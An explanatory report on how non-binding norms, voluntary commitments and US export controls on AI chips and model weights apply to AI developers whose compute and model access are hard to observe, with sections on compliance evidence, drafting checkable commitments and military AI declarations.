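# Non-binding norms and export restrictions for AI developers whose computing power and model access are hard to observe

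## Norms, export restrictions and hard-to-observe AI developers

Non-binding norms and export restrictions are two of the main ways governments try to influence AI developers outside their jurisdiction. A non-binding norm is a stated standard of conduct that creates no legal duty, such as a summit declaration or a company's voluntary commitment. An export restriction requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain places, users or uses. Both work less well when a developer is opaque, meaning that outsiders cannot tell from its disclosures where its computing power comes from or which other firms' models it draws on. A government may then be unable to tell whether the company has kept a promise, or whether it is running its models in a third country on chips the government refused it.

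Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Chips are physical goods that a government can count and stop, so much of the effort to control compute focuses on them. American companies dominate chip design, so US rules matter most. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

### Norms, controls and embargoes

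US rules use the word "embargo" in two senses. A comprehensive embargo bans nearly all trade with a place. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the official guide to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), gives Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria as examples. China is on a longer list of arms-embargoed countries, Country Group D:5, alongside Russia and some twenty others. American firms may sell most ordinary goods to China without a licence, but sales of weapons and advanced AI chips are restricted.

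| Instrument | Legal force | Precision | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding norm | None; a breach costs reputation or goodwill | Usually loose, since the signatories must agree on the words | The signatory itself, then journalists, researchers and other signatories |
| Export control | Binding, with fines, loss of export privileges or prison | High, down to a chip's rated speed | The seller before shipping, then BIS and prosecutors |
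| Embargo | Binding, with similar penalties | Simple: almost everything, to a named place | The seller, banks and customs officers |

The difficulty of compliance rises unevenly down the table. An exporter needs little judgement to obey an embargo, because compliance depends almost entirely on the destination. To obey a chip control, the exporter may have to rate the chip, trace the buyer's ownership and judge how the buyer will use it.

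Official guidance falls between a norm and a rule. BIS publishes advice on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller finds out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS says this advice does not change or interpret the regulations, so failing to follow it is not in itself a violation. But a seller that notices one of the warning signs listed in the advice, cannot explain it and ships anyway may be treated as having "known" about a violation, and shipping with that knowledge is illegal.

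### How compute reaches a developer

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but usually own no factories. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon, and a packaging firm joins it to memory. Server makers build the chips into machines, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data centre. The AI developer may own that data centre or rent time in it from a cloud provider. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every sale along this compute chain gives smugglers an opening, and that US investigators have a harder job because the factories are abroad.

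A developer under US restrictions, in practice most often a Chinese one, can get compute from the chain in four ways.

A developer can buy chips under licence, as some Chinese customers have been able to do with Nvidia's H200 since the US changed its policy in December 2025. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has a record of the sale, but other governments and outside researchers may not know about it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the law requires the agency to withhold certain licensing information unless its release is in the national interest.

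A hard-to-observe AI developer can receive diverted chips, meaning chips moved to a place, user or use that their export authorisation did not cover. The paperwork records a lawful sale to a buyer in a permitted country, but the chips are somewhere else. Estimates of the number of diverted chips run to hundreds of thousands and are very uncertain.

A developer can rent computing capacity abroad and send its work to the chips there over a network. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a firm providing computational capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the regulations. The National Law Review (2026) links this gap to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming top-ten importers of AI chips, though it considers diversion a probable factor too. BIS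 moved to close the gap in November 2026 with its remote-access rule, but WilmerHale considers the legal authority for the rule unclear.

An AI developer can also design its own chip and pay a foundry in another country to make it. The evidence is then in the foundry's order records, under the name of a designer whose real owner the foundry may not know. In January 2025, BIS set out extra checks for foundries and packaging firms in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status. There are now fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

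Two other sources of compute fall outside these four. The first is chips that a country designs and makes at home. These never cross a border, and BIS can affect their supply only indirectly, mainly through separate controls on chipmaking equipment. The second is data centres in the United States that rent compute to foreign customers. These rentals export no chips, and according to the National Law Review's interpretation, the remote-access rule does not restrict them.

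### How a model reaches a developer

A developer can also use models that others have trained, and so benefit from compute it never had. In the simplest model-access chain, the developer has an account directly with the model's owner, who can see its account details and traffic. If the developer buys access through a reseller, the owner sees the reseller but perhaps little about the reseller's customers. Cloud platforms offer many firms' models alongside rented chips. The platform keeps the billing records, and the model's owner may not see the customer at all.

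Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Once a developer has collected the outputs it wants, closing its account does not affect the model it has trained on them. Open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download and run, can be used without an account, but running them still requires chips.

Export law restricts this chain less than it restricts chips. The EAR exclude most publicly available software and technology, so they are hard to apply to published weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement that BIS created in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the requirement and has since removed it.

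The two chains meet when one firm rents compute to train or serve models for another. A supplier who checks only the name on the rental contract will miss the second firm. BIS's remote-access rule covers some of these arrangements, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Three things that may be hidden

"Opaque" can refer to who a developer is, what resources it has, or how it uses them, and a developer may be open about one of these and closed about the others. For example, a well-known company can publish its models without disclosing anything about its chips, and a little-known developer can run a data centre that is clearly visible in satellite images but whose owners are hidden.

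Some restrictions work only if regulators know who the developer is. These include the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that need a licence it usually refuses, and any rule that depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. A new subsidiary or spin-off can get around either, at least until somebody traces the ownership.

Limits on a developer's computing power depend on knowing how much the developer has. A cap on rented compute does little if nobody can total what a customer rents from several providers, and an agreement between rival states to cap their chips would need a count both sides trust. Location checks help in part, because they can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but they can't show whose workloads it is running.

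Use is the hardest thing to observe, because the same servers can train a translation system one week and a targeting system the next. Bans on military end use depend on observing it, as do most voluntary commitments, which tend to concern conduct such as testing a model before release. Norms have one advantage over export controls here, because their signatories have identified themselves, but a developer that never signed has made no commitment that anyone could check.

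A plain destination rule requires less information at the time of sale than any of these, because the exporter only has to know where the goods are going. It fails to control what happens to the goods afterwards.

### How a BIS control works

BIS tells exporters to begin by establishing what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It also asks about supporting conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

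The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the regulations but match no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence. For most listed items, the exporter then consults a chart of countries, where a mark against the destination means the sale needs a licence unless an exception applies. Further prohibitions on particular end users and end uses generally cover everything subject to the regulations, including unlisted goods. BIS can still approve a sale that requires a licence. In its 2023 rule, it presumed denial for chips going to arms-embargoed countries or Macau and approval for most other destinations where a licence was required.

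An American firm may need a licence to sell a server with eight H100 chips to Germany, depending on the buyer. If the buyer is a German university that wants the server for its own research, the sale ordinarily needs no licence. If the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale needs one because the ultimate parent counts. If the buyer is a German-owned data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, the sale needs a licence when the seller has "knowledge" of those rentals.

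"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable. This standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and targets wilful blindness, according to a commentary on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. Under BIS guidance, sellers may generally rely on what the customer says unless they see warning signs, or "red flags", in which case they have to inquire. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Telling sales staff not to ask about end use is no defence and usually makes the penalty worse. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

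A control that depends on the seller's knowledge covers only what the seller knew or had reason to suspect, so an opaque developer with a plausible story and no visible warning signs may be able to buy the item without the seller doing anything wrong. Destination requirements are stricter, because an exporter who misclassifies an item still needs the licence.

BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad, without which it could do little about chips made in Taiwan. A foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it contains more than a minimum share of controlled US content, or if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. The second test is the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq (2023), the version for advanced chips has applied worldwide since November 2023 where the item is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate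 parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, whether that company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

To decide which chips are "advanced", BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers involved. The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate consists of one multiplication and one addition. The formula therefore comes down to:

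TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, shows how to calculate TPP and how to get it wrong. NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the version used in large servers. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* makes clear that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some of the arithmetic when enough of a model's numbers are zero. Without sparsity, the rate is half as high, about 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832, the value in the National Law Review's table of common chips. Using the headline figure would give 31,664, twice the TPP under the regulations. The 16-bit rate, about 989 trillion, gives the same TPP to within rounding when multiplied by 16.

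Since November 2023, the strictest category has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The category also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon, is at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a cluster of smaller ones.

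TPP adds up across chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. It also provides a rough way to convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which makes it equivalent to 2.3 H100s. But TPP is a peak rate and doesn't account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models.

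### US chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on exports to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 it announced a rule, in force from 17 November, that based the chip thresholds on TPP and performance density and extended the licence requirements to more countries and to companies anywhere with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In January 2025 it issued the due-diligence rule for foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule, which provided for worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of the most advanced closed model weights. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. On 19 November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took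 effect. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, tightens the foundry rules and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Following an executive order of September 2026, it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any kind.

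## Drafting voluntary commitments and checking whether they are kept

Chip controls restrict suppliers. A government that wants to influence how a foreign developer uses the chips it already has can often do little more than ask. A voluntary commitment records what the government asked for and what the developer promised, such as testing its models or guarding them against theft.

Scholars of international law describe agreements by three properties. Obligation is how firmly the text binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is how much power the parties give a third party, such as a court or an inspector, to interpret the text and settle disputes. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For example, a company's promise to publish test results within 30 days of a release has no legal force but is very precise.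 Drafters of AI commitments have tended to reduce precision and delegation along with obligation, which makes the commitments much harder to check than necessary.

Governments can agree on non-binding commitments faster than on binding rules, give up less sovereignty, and revise the commitments more easily if they have misjudged the technology. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal. Parties that would never accept a common binding rule may still sign a common statement. In 2026, for example, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework that favours light regulation of AI. But a statement that every party is willing to sign may commit them to little.

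### Whether promises change conduct

The modern argument about compliance began with treaties between states. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They think no statistics could establish either this assumption or its opposite, but they give reasons for finding it plausible. Following a rule already adopted saves a government the effort of weighing the pros and cons each time, negotiators shape agreements to fit their countries' interests, and officials feel obliged to obey what their state has signed. When states fall short, the cause is usually ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time that large changes take, and less often deliberate cheating. If that is right, the way to improve compliance is to clarify the text, help the parties that are struggling and make everyone's conduct easier to see.

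Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that it means much. They imagine a school board member who hears few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, when the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States may likewise choose to sign treaties they can keep without effort. The useful measure is what they call depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. By that measure, some famous agreements look shallow. The SALT II arms treaty let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol.

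Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper commitments are harder to enforce. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With an interest rate of 5% per period, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of never cooperating again sustains a cut of only about 37%. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms treaties had little enforcement behind them, such as the one that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%. They doubt that these treaties are a guide to the future, since the Soviet Union was collapsing.

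Both articles are about states, so applying them to companies takes some care. A company that signs a voluntary commitment usually has no treaty partner that can retaliate in kind. Still, a simple condition carries over. Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a promise, loses L if outsiders find out, and faces a probability p that they will. If it cares only about these costs, it keeps the promise when

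p × L > G

A developer that would gain $10 million from a breach and lose $50 million in business if exposed keeps its promise as long as the chance of exposure is above 20%. If its chips and contracts are so well hidden that the chance is only 5%, the loss would have to exceed $200 million to have the same effect. A non-binding norm has no fines to add to that loss, and goodwill is worth less to a company that sells mainly at home or to its own government. With an opaque developer, most of the effort therefore has to go into raising the chance of exposure. Even that helps only if somebody responds to the breaches that are exposed, as Downs and colleagues point out about arms control. In their account, the United States missed most of Japan's breaches of the naval treaty of the 1920s, and domestic politics held back its response to those it knew about or suspected.

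### What companies did after promising

The most detailed evidence on AI companies comes from the voluntary commitments that fifteen firms made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

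The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, so their higher scores may not mean that the commitments changed their behavior. The only reporting duty that every company met was describing what its models can do, which a company that wants customers would do anyway.

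Companies did much worse on securing model weights. This commitment matters for controlling access to models, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without the owner's permission. The average score was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir is counted as meeting none or all of the commitment, and the paper does both in different places. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Scores may be low partly because companies keep quiet about security to avoid helping attackers. But at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

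High averages can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and got most of their points for that reason. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

The next large set of promises was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The central commitment is to have a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the Seoul commitments among its 37 indicators and grades safety frameworks separately. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts gave grades from A to F. The table combines some of these grades with the list of signatories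 from Wang and colleagues' paper.

| Developer | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Yes | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | Yes | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) |
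| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | D | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No | Yes |

Seven of the nine graded companies signed the Seoul commitments. Five of those have published a framework, although the institute finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Z.ai has published none two years after signing, and the institute urges Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. These are fairly clear shortfalls, since publication is about the easiest of the commitments to check, but the table shows no significant consequence for either company beyond a bad grade.

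The three Chinese developers score poorly, but the French company Mistral comes last and xAI, an American company, also fails. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, which cover much the same ground as the Seoul commitments: safety teams, adversarial testing, data and infrastructure security, and more transparency. None of the three graded Chinese developers has published a full safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. The grades don't separate the effect of a promise from that of the law, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the promise changed a Chinese developer's conduct.

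### What a disclosure score leaves out

Both studies depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. Wang and colleagues note that a zero means they did not find enough public evidence, and that a company may have kept a promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. For the other seven, the score measures whether a company documented its conduct, which it had not promised to do.

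The index has a similar limit. Its grades rest largely on public policies, research and company statements, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey meant to fill the gaps, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of those four got an F and the fourth a D-. Careless companies may avoid surveys, or reviewers may mark down companies they know little about. Nine companies are too few to tell, but Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not, and their overall scores differ by a hundredth of a point, which suggests that answering may have little effect on the score.

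These limits are severe for an opaque developer. A low score can mean either that a developer has no safeguards or that it has good ones and doesn't disclose them. A developer can also score high by publishing well-written documents that nobody has compared with its practice. Scores are given to named companies, so they may miss work that a company moves to an affiliate or contractor. None of the 30 indicators in the first study or the 37 in the second covers where a developer's chips come from or whose models it draws on, so a developer could get full marks on both while training on diverted chips.

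Companies are also disclosing less of the information that such scores depend on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual review by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), and companies now disclose less about computing power, among other subjects. Some of the fall comes from new criteria and from the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. DeepSeek scored low even though it publishes its model weights, so open weights don't show that a company is open about anything else.

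A disclosure score is still useful for checking whether a company has kept a promise to disclose, because in that case a missing document is a breach.

### The White House Accord as a current test

The newest commitment of this kind includes dates, which makes it easier to judge than most. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control the companies agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The Accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called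 it "morally binding".

The original text had no milestones. The White House added some after meeting the companies on 3 December. As quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the verbs in the White House's statement vary in strength. The companies "agreed to" form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They "committed to" having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. But each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, so a company whose committee first meets later will not have broken its commitment.

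On 1 January an outsider can ask each company who its auditor is. The answer will show whether the company met the deadline, but little about the quality of the audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common or government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and largely decide how it is tested. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not require anyone to publish them.

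The Accord also requires more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits of its safety framework, and OpenAI already used outside testers widely, so both can comply while changing little. xAI is a better test, because in July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI can name a staffed team and a credible auditor in January, that would be fair evidence that the Accord changed something. A small complication is that the White House's December list of companies has SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where the September reports had xAI, so outsiders will have to establish which company's team and board to check.

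The Accord doesn't cover the developers that governments find hardest to observe. All six signatories are American and well known. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both firms run large cloud businesses, so a good deal of rented compute comes from companies outside the Accord.

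### Promises that companies take back

A company can also keep a commitment for years and then withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unilaterally if its models came too close to certain danger limits, but it dropped that pledge in the policy's third version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided similar pledges. All four companies had also banned military uses of their models, and they reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

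The pause pledge was dropped because of competition. A developer that stops while its rivals carry on loses its position, and the world may be no safer. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option of a pause, but only one that many companies in several countries, including China, would begin at the same time and on terms all could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither has defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

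The argument about competition is serious and matches the tariff model, in which no country gains by cutting tariffs alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the pledge. The sacrifice required to keep a promise to pause grows from almost nothing to a great deal as a model approaches the limit, so outsiders should expect a company to reconsider the promise at about the time it starts to matter. Good general conduct doesn't prevent this, since Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the index.

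Drafters can't stop a company from revoking a voluntary commitment, but they can make withdrawal visible and slow. A 90-day notice period gives governments and customers time to respond, and a duty to publish reasons lets them address the company's reasoning. Keeping a dated copy of the signed text also helps, because companies revise their policies and, as Wang and colleagues found, often remove old documents from their websites.

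### Choices in drafting

A drafter first has to decide whether the company should promise to do something or to disclose something. A duty to act is worth more if the company keeps it, but an opaque developer can break it without anyone noticing. Outsiders can tell when a company breaks a duty to disclose because the document is missing. The 2023 commitments, for example, included a promise of "protecting children" without a matching duty to disclose, and Meta received credit for a partnership with child-safety groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show the company has met it, which in practice means pairing a duty to act with a duty to disclose.

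The next decision is which models, chips or companies the promise covers, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any then released. In September the scope changed to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have released a model to which its promises applied. A numerical threshold avoids this kind of ambiguity, but Chayes and Chayes warn that precision generates loopholes, because whatever the text leaves out looks permitted. A chip count, for example, gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Numbers also go out of date, so the parties should set a review date and keep the old number in force unless they agree on a new one.

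Drafters can easily include a deadline, and the Accord shows that it makes a large difference. Without one, a company that has done nothing can always say it is still working on its commitment.

The commitment should also name who will check compliance. If it only requires "an independent auditor", the company will choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason not to offend it. A list of acceptable auditors, drawn up jointly by the signatories or by a government body, reduces this problem. The commitment should specify what the auditor can access, since an auditor who sees only what it is given can't say much about what the company has left out.

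Finally, most voluntary commitments set no consequence for failing to report, so a company that never reports looks much the same as one whose report nobody has read. A commitment can instead state that a late or missing report counts as a failure to comply, and that a named body will announce the failure publicly on a fixed date. This requires no legal power, and nobody has to accuse the company of lying, which governments and researchers are often unwilling to do on thin evidence.

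The more exact a commitment is, the fewer companies will sign it, and those with something to hide will probably be the first to refuse. Drafters can limit these refusals by asking different things of different companies. Wang and colleagues criticise the 2023 text for applying nearly the same demands to all sixteen signatories, including some that barely develop models. A cloud provider or server maker may be willing to report on its large customers even when those customers would not sign anything themselves. When a developer is hard to observe, it may be better to negotiate a commitment with its more visible suppliers.

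### Rewriting a vague promise about compute

Suppose a developer offers the following: "We will use our computing resources responsibly and in line with applicable rules." No outsider could ever show that the developer had broken this promise. A version that an outsider could check might read:

> Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the company will publish the largest number of AI chips of each type that it and every entity it controls owned or rented at any time in the quarter. It will also name each rental provider and each country where the chips were located. This duty applies when the total exceeds 1,000 H100-equivalents, calculated from total processing performance. An auditor from the agreed list will compare the figures with invoices, rental contracts and electricity bills, and will publish its opinion within a further 60 days. If the figures or the opinion are late, the secretariat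 will list the company as "not reporting" on the next working day. The company will give 90 days' public notice, with reasons, before it changes or leaves this commitment.

The threshold of 1,000 is only an illustration. The clause uses the quarterly peak because a count on a single day would miss chips that the company rented for two months and then gave up.

Suppose the company reports owning 6,000 H100s and renting 2,000 B200s. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per B200, the total is 6,000 + 2,000 × 2.3, or about 10,600 H100-equivalents, more than ten times the threshold. If the rental provider's contract shows 3,000 B200s, an auditor who reads it will find 1,000 unreported chips, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s, or over a fifth of the reported total.

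| Part of the clause | What an outsider can check | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by a fixed date | Whether they appeared | Nothing |
| Chips by type and country | The arithmetic, and any sites or sales already known from elsewhere | That it has no other chips |
| Every entity it controls | Company registers, where these name the real owners | That it has no hidden affiliates |
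| The auditor's opinion | Who the auditor is and what it concluded | That the auditor saw every invoice and contract |
| Responsible use | Nothing | Everything |

The new clause doesn't cover the last row, which is what the original promise was about. It replaces a promise about use, which outsiders can't observe, with one about possession, which they can partly observe. A drafter who cares about a particular use could add a duty to disclose it, for example by listing the models trained on the reported chips, but only the developer would know whether the list was complete.

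The third column is shortest where somebody else holds a record of the same fact. A provider, for example, knows how many chips it rented out and has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts. The clause asks for providers' names so that a journalist or a government can ask the provider the same question, even if the provider has signed nothing.

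## Applying norms and controls to military AI developers

A military AI developer is any organisation that builds or adapts AI for armed forces, whether a defence ministry's laboratory, an arms manufacturer, or a civilian company or university with some military work. A civilian company that keeps its chips secret can still agree to show an auditor its invoices, but armed forces seldom show theirs to anyone outside their own government. Anyone applying voluntary commitments or export controls to military developers therefore has less evidence to work with.

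### What the non-binding statements ask

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. It lists ten measures that endorsing states say they will implement. These include legal reviews, oversight of high-consequence systems by senior officials, a defined use for each system, testing throughout its life, and safeguards such as a way to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. States should also train operators not to trust a machine's output too readily. None of the measures bans a type of weapon or requires a person to approve each attack. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number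 at 54 in March 2024. The South China Morning Post noted that China was not on the early list.

The Netherlands also initiated a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's Call to Action, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that summit's Pathways to Action on the day. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 names, but did not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

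The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. REAIM (2026) invites states to keep audit trails, write testing requirements into procurement, and give operators time to become familiar with a system before using it in operations. It also asks states to share their methods for legal reviews, but only "where consistent with national security".

The UN General Assembly has passed its own resolutions on military AI. Its December 2025 resolution, which mainly arranged a meeting, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). On the same day, the Assembly made a more specific demand of nuclear powers, that they keep human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. That resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia,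 Britain and France voted against it.

| Statement | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Launched it | Not among the early endorsers |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
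| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States had voted for a similar UN resolution in 2024. The US delegation explained the change by saying that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". The United States then did not attend the three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026 that the resolution had arranged, according to Klare (2026). China's reasons for not signing in A Coruña are less clear. A Chinese commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* blames vague principles and a framework that favours countries already ahead, but this is not an official explanation.

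### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the one part of military AI on which states have agreed to draft international rules. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

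On 21 November 2026 the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a committee of the General Assembly. Supporters could move the talks to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but the leading military powers could then decline to join any resulting agreement.

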